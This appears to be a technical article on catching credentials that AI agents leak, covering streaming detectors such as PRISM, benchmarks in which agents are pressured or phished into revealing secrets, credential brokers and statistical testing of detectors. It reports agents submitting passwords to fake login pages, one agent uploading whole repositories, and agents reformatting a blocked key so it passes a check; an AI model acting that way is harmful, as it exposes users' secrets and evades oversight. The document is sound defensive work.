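A model produces text a few characters at a time, and many programs send each piece on immediately, so a detector can also miss a credential if it checks the pieces separately. For example, it may see `ork_7Qm2Zt` and then `V9xLc4RbN8sHd3`, and match neither. To catch a 24-character Orkney key, it has to hold back the latest 23 characters until more arrive. For GitHub's new installation tokens, it would have to hold back about 520 characters, the length of nearly ninety words of ordinary prose.

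A prefix such as `ork_` shortens the delay, because the detector can send text normally and start withholding it only when the prefix appears. A password has no prefix, and if the only clue comes after the password, as in "heron42lake is the new database password", the detector has to wait for the rest of the sentence.

Models also reformat what they copy. An agent may put a key in a table that breaks it across two lines, or give only its first and last few characters. When it passes a file to a tool as JSON, line breaks become `\n`, and the `n` directly before a key can prevent a match if the detector's regex requires a word boundary there.

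A developer can investigate an alert about source code the next morning. An agent may push a commit and send a message within seconds, so the detector must allow or block the output without human review or make the agent wait for that review. Human review doesn't guarantee that a credential will be caught, either. Commands in Claude Code's settings file are normally there because a user saw and approved them, including any passwords they contained.

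### PRISM: checking while the model writes

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a detector that works while the model generates text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In ordinary prose, several tokens are usually plausible, but when the model copies a key from its context, the next token becomes almost certain after the first few characters. The detector checks for this drop in uncertainty.

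The drop is also a fall in the model's entropy over its next token, which is low while the model is copying a key. Scanners measure a different entropy, the Shannon entropy of the key's characters, which is high for a random key.

A model predicts tokens with the same confidence when it copies a commit hash or quotes a file as when it leaks a credential, so PRISM combines 16 signals into a risk score between 0 and 1. PRISM lets a token through if its score is low, replaces it with `[MASK]` if the score is moderate, and stops the output if the score is high.

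Because uncertainty doesn't depend on the format of a key, PRISM might catch formats that no rule describes. But it gives more weight to credential-like patterns, such as a name followed by a value, than to low entropy (0.883 versus 0.554). A password in a sentence would set off the pattern signal less reliably. Tapwal and colleagues don't report their main results separately for familiar and unfamiliar formats.

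PRISM was tested on 2,000 artificial tasks, many of which tried to make AI agents reveal secrets. The agents were four small open models that worked in sequence, and each could read everything the earlier ones had written. Without a defence, they leaked at least one secret in 71.2 percent of tasks. The rate was nearly as high, 70.4 percent, when the pressure to reveal secrets was low.

| Defence | Tasks that still leaked | Leaking tasks prevented | Secrets leaked per task |
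|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | 11.52 |
| Presidio, a detector of personal data | 65.8% | 8% | 3.01 |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 10% | 5.97 |
| A language model as judge | 63.1% | 11% | 3.36 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 49.3% | 31% | 7.58 |
| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 39% | 0.45 |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 19.2% | 73% | 2.49 |
| Span tagger | 15.0% | 79% | 0.15 |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 100% | 0.00 |

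The third column is calculated from the second. The paper gives PRISM's recall as 0.712, even though PRISM let nothing through, because in all rows but one the paper's "recall" is the fall in the leak rate, here from 71.2 percent to zero. A perfect defence couldn't score higher than 0.712 on that measure, and its F1 couldn't exceed the 0.832 that PRISM achieved.

An operator should count tasks as well as secrets (last column), because one working key may be enough for a thief. *detect-secrets* removed 96 percent of the leaked secrets, but 43 percent of tasks still leaked, usually with about one secret left in each.

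PRISM's perfect result is weak evidence of how well it catches unfamiliar credentials, because PRISM also uses a form of known-value matching. It stores a hash of every eight-character piece of each registered secret and checks the output for those pieces. This could catch an Orkney key that the risk score had missed, but only if the operator had registered the key.

The stored hashes also protect the secrets poorly. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ strings of eight letters and digits, so a computer that tries ten billion a second could go through them all in about six hours. Since the pieces overlap, anyone who recovered one could quickly work out the next.

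The test also doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. Every defence in it had a precision of 100 percent, including TruffleHog, which had a precision of 6 percent on SecretBench. The tasks evidently contained few harmless strings that look like keys. The paper also reports that 89.3 percent of outputs passed through PRISM unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because PRISM had to change the output of at least the 71.2 percent of tasks that would otherwise have leaked.

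The full version of PRISM needs the model's token probabilities, which companies that host models online don't always provide. A text-only version had leaks in 1.4 percent of tasks, so the text signals account for most of PRISM's success. That version is more practical for most operators, though they would need to test it on their own agents' text.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator's agents produce 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain one credential each. Eighty of the credentials have formats the detector was designed for, and it catches 95 percent of those. Suppose it catches 36 percent of the other 20, which was Privacy Filter's recall on secrets without clues.

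| Credential | Outputs | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| All | 100 | 83.2 | 16.8 |

The detector misses about 17 credentials, and 13 of them are in unfamiliar formats, although those formats account for only a fifth of all the credentials. Perfect rules for the familiar formats would prevent four of these misses. Doubling recall on the unfamiliar formats, from 36 to 72 percent, would prevent about seven.

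Now suppose the detector also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the 9,900 clean outputs, which makes 99 false alarms:

precision = 83.2 / (83.2 + 99) ≈ 46%

More than half of the alerts are false, even though the detector correctly passes 99 percent of clean outputs. Precision also falls as credentials become rarer. If only ten outputs in 10,000 contained one, with the same mix, precision would be about 8 percent.

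### When the agent repeats a credential

The figure of 12.8 escapes is based on a 36 percent chance of catching each unfamiliar credential. But a rule library tends to catch either every credential of a given format or none, as it did in Mishra's tests.

Suppose all 20 unfamiliar credentials are copies of one Orkney key, which the agent repeats in every status report. If the detector had an independent 36 percent chance of catching each copy, its chance of missing all 20 would be 0.64²⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. It would almost certainly catch at least one, and the operator could then revoke the key. But a detector with no rule or other method that catches Orkney keys would miss every copy. The operator would get no alert and have no reason to revoke the key, so the agent would keep repeating it.

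Several agents working together create more opportunities for this. If each of n later agents has at least a probability δ of repeating a credential, Tapwal and colleagues put the chance that at least one does so at no less than

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

If each of three later agents has a 10 percent chance of repeating the key, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent. This calculation treats the agents as independent, but once one repeats the key, the others have another copy to read.

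### Where to check

An operator can check text before it enters the model, at each tool call, or in the final output.

| Checkpoint | What the detector can read | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before text enters the model | Command output, files, pasted messages | The model has not yet read the credential |
| At each tool call | The exact command, file or message, and usually where it is going | The credential is in the context and perhaps in logs |
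| Final output | The whole reply | Every tool call has run |

Checking text before the model reads it prevents the most leaks, because a model can't repeat a key it has never read. But the agent may need the removed value, and false alarms do more damage at this stage than at later ones. If the detector mistakes a commit hash for a key and removes it, the agent can't look up the commit. If the detector removes a password from a settings file that the agent then edits and saves, the agent may write `[REDACTED]` over the real password.

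A check at each tool call runs just before the agent commits code or sends a message, so it can still prevent a leak. The detector also receives the call's whole argument, which avoids the problem of scanning text in pieces. A check on the final output is the easiest to add, but it comes too late if the agent has already pushed a key to a public repository.

None of these checks covers text that the agent's own software sends without a tool call. Sonar reports that a researcher found xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. A key and a password that the researcher had planted appeared unredacted in the traffic. Catching such a leak requires checking the network connection.

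Placing the same detector at all three checkpoints doesn't help with a credential format it never detects. Different methods at different points are more useful, such as a learned detector on incoming text and known-value matching at each tool call. A check that looks for credential formats gives little protection if an agent, or a person directing it, deliberately disguises a credential.

### Checking the destination

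Some tool calls are supposed to contain a credential. An agent logging in to a bank has to send the password, so a detector that blocks every password also blocks every login. Whether to block a call should depend on who receives the credential.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell real login pages from fake ones. The agents worked in a sealed environment and had account details for 15 fictional services. In 512 scenarios, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In another 256, the user asked only for help sorting an inbox, which contained either a phishing message or a genuine one. The benchmark counted a leak only if the agent submitted account information to an unauthorised page.

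The seven models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.6-luna, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. All of them leaked information, both when the user had asked them to log in and when they were sorting an inbox without being asked to log in. Every model leaked less when sorting an inbox, but also left more genuine requests unfinished.

Another set of scenarios paired a phishing message with a real task, such as a bill that did need attention, and gave the agent access to the service's true address. The models ignored the fake link and logged in at the true address in 0 to 27.7 percent of these cases. In the rest, they either leaked credentials or left the task unfinished.

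These agents were deceived, so the results don't measure how often an agent leaks a key by accident. But they do show that a detector at the tool call needs a list of which addresses may receive which credential. The password is the same string on the real page and the fake one, so analyzing the string can't distinguish the two cases. When the user had asked for a login, giving the models such a list and instructing them to check it reduced both leaks and unfinished tasks for most models. Software that enforces the list would not depend on the model's judgement.

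### Redact, block or hold for review

Once the detector has raised an alert, it can remove the string, stop the output, or hold it until a person decides.

Redaction lets the agent continue, so it suits logs and status reports, where a missing string seldom matters. It does more harm in code and commands, which may fail without the string or, worse, run with the placeholder. Redaction also requires the detector to find exactly where the credential starts and ends.

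Blocking avoids that problem but is more disruptive when the alert is false. In the worked example, the detector would stop 99 clean outputs. An agent that receives an error may also try again, and if it formats the key differently, the new version may pass the detector. The error message should therefore tell the agent to leave the credential out, but should not quote the credential, because the message also enters the agent's context.

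Human review is the most accurate way to handle an alert, but also the slowest. The example produces about 182 alerts, which would take about six hours to review at two minutes each. Reviewers who find that more than half the alerts are false may start approving the flagged outputs by habit, as users do with permission prompts.

An operator can vary the response to an alert according to the strength of the evidence and where the text is going. If the string matches a registered credential, or the issuer confirms that it works, a false alarm is unlikely and the detector can safely block the output. If the string only looks random, the detector can redact it from an internal log, but hold an email to a customer or a push to a public repository for review, because those can't be taken back.

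If a credential has already leaked, the operator has to revoke or replace it, because deleting the text isn't enough. The Hacker News reported that old versions of Claude Code's settings file contained 734 secrets that were no longer in any current copy, usually because someone had deleted the file. Anyone could still read those secrets in the repositories' history.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

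A detector has less to catch if the agent never receives the credential. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends giving an agent only the files and content it needs for the task. Reed relays Apiiro's advice to replace credentials in commands with a variable such as `$DB_URL`, which the computer swaps for the real value when the command runs. This keeps the password out of the command, the log and the saved rule. But the agent can still print the variable's value, and some of the skills that Chen and colleagues examined printed their settings to help diagnose problems.

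A credential broker closes that gap. It is a program, separate from the agent, that holds the credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf:

1. The agent asks to send a message through Orkney, without a key.
2. The broker checks that this agent may send mail and that the request is going to Orkney's real address.
3. The broker adds the key and forwards the request.
4. It returns Orkney's response to the agent.

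The broker keeps the key from the agent, so the agent can't leak it, whatever the key's format. If the broker also sends each credential only to the service it belongs to, a fake login page can't collect one.

The operator has to connect the broker to every service the agents use, including old ones that require a password typed into a form. If the broker fails, all the agents stop, and an intruder who takes it over gains every credential in it. The broker also doesn't stop an agent from misusing its access, for example by mailing the wrong customer. The broker should check the responses it returns, because the response to a request to create a new user may contain a new password.

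Short-lived tokens limit the harm from a leak but don't prevent the leak itself. The service issues a token that works for, say, an hour, and the agent's software requests a new one when needed. Of the repositories that Apiiro found with secrets in the current settings file, half had exposed that file for at least 217 days. Reed also cites Truffle Security's finding that 81 percent of the leaked keys it reported last year still worked six months later. In either case, an hour-long token would have expired long before then.

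Even a one-hour token lifetime may be too long if a thief is watching for leaks. toolpotion (2026), in *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo*, mentions cases that the security research group Unit 42 described, of leaked keys going on sale within minutes. Not every service offers short-lived tokens, and a long task can fail halfway if its token expires and the software doesn't renew it. To request new tokens, the software also needs a lasting credential, which the operator has to keep away from the agent. Known-value matching becomes harder too, since the operator must add each token to the registry as soon as the service issues it.

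Narrow permissions reduce what a leaked credential can do. If an agent that writes sales reports has a password that only lets it read one database, a thief who gets the password can read that database but not delete it. Apiiro found, among other credentials, an administrator's key to a database company's own cloud account and the owner's password for a database of medical records, both of which allowed far more. The main difficulty is deciding what each task requires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops until somebody widens them, and an operator who tires of doing this may grant the agent full access.

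These measures cover the operator's own credentials, but not those that an agent comes across in customers' files or pasted messages. Suppose that in the worked example a broker removes all 80 familiar credentials and ten of the 20 unfamiliar ones, and the other ten belong to customers. With a recall of 36 percent, the detector now misses about six credentials instead of 17. But it still raises about 100 false alarms and catches only 3.6 credentials, so its precision falls from 46 percent to about 3.5 percent. If every alert were held for review, someone would have to read nearly 30 alerts for each real credential, so the operator would probably do better to redact most of the flagged text automatically.

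## Testing for credentials nobody thought of

The worked example in the previous section assumed that a detector catches 36 percent of unfamiliar credentials, a figure taken from one model's results on secrets without clues. An operator can measure this rate for its own detector instead, but text collected by other scanners is unsuitable because it was selected using those scanners' rules. The test credentials have to come from a source that the detector's developers did not influence.

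### Hold out whole issuers

The cheapest test makes familiar credentials unfamiliar.

1. Choose an issuer that the detector knows, such as SendGrid.
2. Delete every rule and keyword written for that issuer. If the detector includes a trained model, remove the issuer's keys from the training data and train the model again.
3. Run the detector on the issuer's keys and count how many it still finds.
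4. Restore everything and repeat with the next issuer.

When an issuer's credentials are held out, the detector can find them only by general means, such as a catch-all rule or a model's use of context. Issuers that share a format have to be held out together, because removing DeepSeek's keys from the training data achieves little if OpenAI's older keys, which also begin with `sk-`, are still there.

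Developers more often split their data at random, string by string. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, measured how much this overstates a model's performance. They compared the 200 characters on either side of each candidate value in SecretBench and found that 69.3 percent of candidates had exactly the same context as another candidate. They then tested several models on 23,352 of the candidates, first with a random split and then on contexts that had no copy or near-copy in the collection.

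| Model | Recall, random split | Recall, unique contexts | MCC, random split | MCC, unique contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 86% | 56% | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence) | 94% | 79% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT (a language model for code) | 98% | 92% | 0.97 | 0.90 |

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for guessing. Unlike F1, it also counts the harmless strings that the detector correctly ignores.

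Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the models tested on unique contexts had trained mostly on duplicates. Even the 92 percent figure doesn't measure recall on new formats, because the model had trained on other keys from the same issuers.

Two problems make the recall measured on a held-out issuer too high. If the issuer is SendGrid, for example, whoever wrote a catch-all rule may have had SendGrid keys in mind when setting the rule's length limits. An operator also can't remove SendGrid keys from the public text on which a large language model first trained.

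### Freeze the detector at a date

Testing on credential formats newer than the detector avoids both problems. GitHub started issuing its long installation tokens on 27 April 2026, so an operator could run a scanner's last release from March on those tokens.

The freeze has to cover the rules, the settings and the model. The relevant date for a language model is the end of its training data, which can be many months before its release. For a credential format, it is when the issuer first used the format, not when a scanner added a rule for it. A model's training data may well have included Snowflake's keys, for instance, before GitHub added a detector for them.

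Running each later release on the same tokens also shows how many days pass between the first token and the first release that finds it. During that time, the library's rules don't protect the operator.

A time split is realistic but small, because an operator may hear of only a dozen or so new formats in a year. Most of these will come from large issuers that announce their changes. These issuers' new keys often have a prefix, which makes them easier to find than the bare hexadecimal key of an unannounced internal tool.

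### Ask people who haven't seen the rules

An operator can get more credential formats by having people invent them. These people should not see the detector's rules, earlier test strings or results, and the detector's developer should not know which kinds of credential they invent. Gorijala concedes in *SecretSifter* that if a scanner's developer knew which kinds of credential a test contained, the scanner's recall on that test doesn't show how well it would do elsewhere.

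When someone is inventing test credentials, it is better to give them a situation than an example. One person might imagine running a small parcel service and needing to issue keys to customers. Another might imagine having to give a colleague a database password over the phone, in Polish. Each person writes a recipe for the credential, and a program generates strings from it.

The method of generating test strings matters because a string can have the right shape but be one that no issuer would ever create, and missing it does no harm. The SendGrid keys ending in a hyphen that Mishra generated may be such strings.

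One person's formats tend to resemble each other, so twenty people inventing three formats each make a better test than three people inventing twenty each. The invented formats can expose assumptions that rule writers share, such as that a key has at least ten characters or contains no spaces, but they can't show how often real keys break those assumptions. People who have used GitHub's tokens will tend to imitate them, which makes the test too easy.

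### Put every format in every context

When a detector misses a string, the cause may be the string or the text around it. To separate the two, the tester puts each format in each context. Suppose a detector gives these results, with ten strings per cell (the numbers are invented):

| Format | After `API_KEY=` | Clue before, in a sentence | Clue after, in a sentence | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
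| Prefix and 20 random characters | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 32 hexadecimal digits | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Four words joined by full stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 67% | 60% | 33% | 27% |

The detector misses the word-based keys everywhere, so better context won't help. It finds the hexadecimal keys only if the text in front of them identifies them. An operator could partly fix this by passing the agent's command to the detector along with the output. A tester who had put the prefixed keys only in assignments and the hexadecimal keys only in bare output could not have told these two faults apart.

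At least one context should use a neutral variable name, because a name that suggests a secret can hide every miss, as it did in the first version of Mishra's boundary-mutation test. The tester should also put harmless values, such as a commit hash, an order number or the value in `SORT_KEY=last_name`, in the same contexts. Otherwise a detector that flags everything after the word "key" would look excellent.

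### Count formats, not strings

Suppose a detector finds all 400 test strings, 40 from each of ten formats. If each string had an independent chance p of a miss, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

But if a detector finds either all the strings of a format or none, as the scanners in Mishra's comparison did, there are only ten observations:

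p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A detector that misses a quarter of all formats would still pass the test about one time in eighteen, so passing doesn't rule out a miss rate that high.

| Formats tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the share of formats missed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A learned detector may find some strings of a format and miss others, in which case the effective sample size is between the number of formats and the number of strings. Statisticians calculate it as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of strings, m is the number per format, and ρ measures how alike the results within a format are, from 0 (no more than between formats) to 1 (identical). The 400 strings count as ten observations if ρ is 1, about 20 if it is 0.5, and about 82 if it is 0.1.

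Nobody seems to have measured ρ for a learned secret detector, but it is unlikely to be near zero. *PrivDrift* (2026) tested whether chat models reveal private details that users have told them. GPT-OSS-120B revealed email addresses in 78 percent of its responses and US social security numbers in 0.14 percent. Revealing a secret is a different task from detecting one, but the result shows that a language model's behaviour can also depend heavily on the type of value.

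The same reasoning applies to comparing two detectors. With the sign test that Mishra used, if one detector finds every format the other finds, it must also find at least six that the other misses for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Even the 26 percent bound holds only if the ten formats in the sample are a random draw from all the formats the detector will encounter. Nobody can make that draw, because no complete list of those formats exists. Ten formats from cloud companies support no bound for passwords. The bound also gives every format equal weight. A detector that misses one format in twenty could still miss most of an operator's leaks if the operator's agents use that format every day.

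### Estimating what two detectors both missed

An operator with two detectors could try to estimate the total number of secrets from how much their findings overlap. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, tag them and let them go. If a fifth of the next catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

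If one detector finds n₁ secrets, the other finds n₂, and m are the same, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

A hypothetical collection contains 1,000 secrets, 200 of them in formats that neither of two detectors was designed to catch. One detector finds 600 secrets and the other finds 500, including 375 that the first also finds.

N = 600 × 500 / 375 = 800

The estimate is correct for the 800 secrets that the detectors had some chance of finding, but it leaves out the other 200. Together, the detectors found 600 + 500 − 375 = 725 secrets. The operator would conclude that 75 remain and that the combined recall is 91 percent. In fact, 275 remain and the recall is 72.5 percent. The estimate would still be 800 if there were 2,000 secrets in unknown formats instead of 200, because the three counts would be the same.

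The formula requires every secret to have the same chance of being found, and each detector's findings to be independent of the other's, as *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* explains for surveys of people. Secret detectors break both conditions, since almost all of them find GitHub tokens easily and have trouble with passwords. Human inspectors break them too, and Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that unmet assumptions lead to underestimates of the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

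The benchmark in *Secrets That Survive Everything* can be used to check the estimate on real secrets. Claude found 166 of its 194 credentials and the best scanner found 151. The paper's pairwise comparison implies that 150 of these were the same. The estimated total is therefore 166 × 151 / 150, or about 167, which is also the number the two found between them. An operator relying on this estimate would have concluded that no credentials were left, but a human analyst had found 27 more.

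False alarms push the estimate up instead. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) used the method to count links between the parts of a very large computer-checked proof. They had a complete list of the links and a second list from a text search, and they show that the estimate is then too high by a factor of 1 / the search's precision. Their simplest search had a precision of 81.8 percent and gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number.

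In the example with 1,000 secrets, suppose the second detector also reports 125 harmless strings and nobody removes them. The estimate becomes 600 × 625 / 375 = 1,000, which is correct only because the false alarms happen to raise it by as much as the unknown formats lower it.

Detectors that specialise in different issuers also inflate the estimate. On SecretBench, Gitleaks found 478 API keys, TruffleHog found 211, and they shared about 48, which gives an estimate of about 2,100. The collection lists 641. Both scanners may have missed well over a thousand keys, or they may have rules for different issuers, and the counts are consistent with either explanation. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) argues that models can fit the same data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. It recommends producing no estimate if nobody can justify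 the assumption behind it, and nobody can justify one for formats that neither detector has rules for.

### Learning from formats seen only once

The Good-Turing estimate answers a different question, namely how likely it is that the next credential will have a format not seen before. It needs a sample that someone collected without a detector. Suppose reviewers read a random selection of outputs and find 500 credentials in 60 formats, 20 of which occur only once. The estimate is the number of formats seen once divided by the number of credentials:

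20 / 500 = 4%

The formats seen once are rare ones that the sample included by chance, so it probably missed others about as rare. If every format had appeared many times, a new one would be unexpected.

I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. In fuzzing, the estimate gives the chance that the next input will trigger behaviour the fuzzer hasn't yet seen. If the fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate also puts an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). Böhme tried the method on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer chose its inputs based partly on earlier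 results.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to the users of newly released software and argue that it errs on the safe side by overestimating. It does so only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true value 27.7 percent, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53 percent of runs. The 4 percent for new credential formats is also a best guess, and the true value could be higher.

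The result also depends on how the sample was collected. If a detector had collected the 500 credentials, any format it can't detect would be missing from the sample and would not affect the estimate. Copies also distort the result, so if an agent repeats one Orkney key fifty times, the reviewers should count it once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against the opposite problem, lists with a single entry per defect. A scanner's own test suite, with one example for each rule, is such a list, and the formula would give it a meaningless 100 percent.

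The estimate is more useful when combined with a test on invented formats. If 4 percent of credentials have a new format and the detector misses 64 percent of those, it will miss about 2.6 percent of all credentials for this reason.

### Paying people to beat the detector

Finding rare mistakes in random samples takes a lot of work. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of a program that looks for hate speech on web pages. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the program correctly classifies 95 percent of pages of each kind, someone would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one page of hate speech that the program missed.

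They paid people online to look for such pages instead. The first version offered up to 50 cents for each page the program misclassified, but participants could wait hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed the program's classification immediately. In that version, participants mainly submitted harmless pages that the program flagged, because those were easier to find, and some cheated. In response, the researchers made finding missed hate speech a separate task. They also began to pay more for mistakes the program had made with greater confidence.

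| Task | Errors among pages that participants submitted | Errors in a sample spread over confidence levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | more than 25% | 16% |

The comparison is biased towards the paid search, because participants could check the program's result before submitting a page, and the figures leave out pages they tried but didn't submit. The kind of error is more informative than the rate. In a quarter of the errors participants found, the program had rated the page harmless with full confidence. The errors also had enough in common for a new model to learn them.

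An operator could run the same game with a secret detector. Participants write a message or command that contains a fake credential, and earn money if the detector misses the credential and a second person agrees that a reader would recognise it. The operator should pay for each new format or wording, not for each string. Otherwise, participants will submit many variations of the first success.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, let an algorithm direct the search. In one of their experiments, a model had trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The method works in two stages:

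1. An algorithm groups the model's confident predictions by their features and confidence scores. White dogs, brown dogs and white cats end up in different groups.
2. A person checks one item from each group. The algorithm then chooses which group to sample next, favouring those with many errors so far but still trying groups it has sampled little.

On the pictures, this method found errors more efficiently than checking at random or checking the least confident predictions. For a secret detector, the items would be strings it let through, grouped by length, characters and the command that produced them.

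The method assumes, as Lakkaraju and colleagues state, that errors cluster and that the available features describe the clusters. Otherwise the search does no better than picking at random. Missed credentials probably do cluster, since a detector tends to miss all the keys of a format. But the algorithm can search only text that the operator already has, whereas a person can make up a format that hasn't yet appeared in any log.

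*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. A program derives simple rules that approximate the model's confident decisions, and workers read a rule and try to find exceptions to it. Many secret scanners already consist of readable rules, so an operator could skip deriving them. But people who have seen the rules can no longer serve as blind authors. The number of misses they find also depends on their skill and pay, so it doesn't measure the detector's miss rate.

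### Planted credentials

A planted credential, or honeytoken, is a fake that no person or program has any reason to use. If someone tries to log in with it, the operator gets an alarm. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, notes that this works even after a thief has copied the credential and left, and even if nobody noticed the break-in. The alarm comes from the server that receives the login attempt, so it works even if no detector recognizes the credential's format.

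An operator can also measure a detector's recall directly by planting fake credentials. The operator puts fakes in new formats into the settings files, tickets and messages of a test environment, lets agents do ordinary work there, then searches every output for the exact values and their Base64 forms. Each match is a leak found without the detector, and the share of these leaks that the detector flagged is its recall on text that agents really write. The search will miss fakes that an agent has split up or described in words.

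The alarm needs more care with agents than with people. Weinberg treats any use of a planted credential as a clear violation, but an agent asked why mail isn't sending might test a planted mail key in good faith, so the operator should log where each attempt comes from. The planted credentials also have to be convincing. Weinberg's program builds them from an organisation's own service and domain names. All 32 passed a scoring formula, compared with two of 32 made from templates. No people judged them, so it is unclear whether they would fool a thief.

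A real key can serve the same purpose once its owner has replaced it. *Secrets That Survive Everything* recommends an alert on any later use of the old key, which it attributes to an attacker who kept a copy. The use could also come from a program the owner has forgotten.

### Abuse reports and outputs marked clean

An issuer can recognise its own keys in any format, so its reports of suspicious use also don't depend on the detector. For keys to Azure's API gateway, *Secrets That Survive Everything* suggests looking for use outside working hours, unusually many calls and unexpected locations. When a report arrives, the operator can search its stored outputs for the key to find out whether the detector scanned it and missed it. Giving each agent its own key makes the source easier to trace. These reports cover only keys that someone misused conspicuously, so a lack of reports is weak evidence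 that the detector missed nothing.

The remaining way to get evidence is for people to read outputs that the detector marked clean. In the worked example of 10,000 outputs, about 9,800 passed, and 17 of those contained a credential. A reviewer who read 300 of the passed outputs at random would probably find nothing. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of passed outputs containing a credential would then be 1 percent. That is about 98 outputs, almost as many as the 100 that contained a credential before screening. Reviewers would need to read about 1,580 outputs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 17, which would take 26 hours at a minute each.

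Reviewers can find more missed credentials in the same time by choosing outputs by risk. Suppose 1,000 of the passed outputs came from tasks in which the agent read a settings file or logged in somewhere, and these contain 14 of the 17 missed credentials. Reviewers who read 500 of these and 500 of the others can expect to find about seven, compared with fewer than two in a random 1,000. To estimate the total, they count each find in the risky group twice, because they read half of that group, and each find among the others nearly 18 times. If they find nothing among the others, those outputs could still contain up to about 53 missed credentials.

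Reviewers overlook secrets too, particularly passwords made of ordinary words. Mixing some known fakes into their pile shows how many they catch.

### A test plan for an agent's output check

Before testing, the operator freezes the detector's version, rules, model and thresholds and records the date. The operator then prepares six contexts taken from its agents' real work: an assignment whose name suggests a credential, an assignment with a neutral name, a sentence with a clue before the value, one with a clue after it, bare command output, and a tool call in JSON. Each format in the first three tests appears in all six contexts, with five different strings per context.

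| Test | Sample | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out issuers | 30 issuers, 900 strings | Recall for each issuer with its rules removed |
| Formats newer than the detector | As many as the operator can date | Number found out of number tested, and days until a release finds each |
| Invented formats | 60 from 20 blind authors, 1,800 strings | Recall by format and by context |
| Harmless text | 3,000 real outputs that people have checked | False alarms per 1,000 outputs |
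| Planted credentials | 60 in a test environment | Leaks flagged out of all leaks found by exact search |
| Outputs marked clean | 1,000, half from risky tasks | Estimated number missed, and the reviewers' own recall on fakes |
| Paid search | Ten people for half a day | A list of missed formats and wordings, without a rate |

The main result is recall on the invented formats, averaged so that each format counts equally. If the detector finds about half of them, 60 formats give a margin of roughly plus or minus 13 percentage points. If it misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is 4.9 percent. That bound rises to 14 percent if each author's formats succeed or fail together, because there are then only 20 independent observations. The report should state both bounds and list the missed formats by name. Passwords have no format, so they belong in a separate row, where the operator should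 count the people who wrote them rather than formats.

When an output check redacts credentials, a detection counts only if the detector marks the whole credential. Partial detections go in a separate column. With 3,000 outputs, a false-alarm rate near 1 percent has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, provided the outputs come from many different tasks.

The developers should see the results for only half of the invented formats. They will write rules for the formats the detector missed, and those formats will then no longer test how well it catches unfamiliar credentials. The results for the other half show whether the detector has also improved on formats the developers haven't seen. Before the next test, new authors should write formats to replace the half the developers saw.
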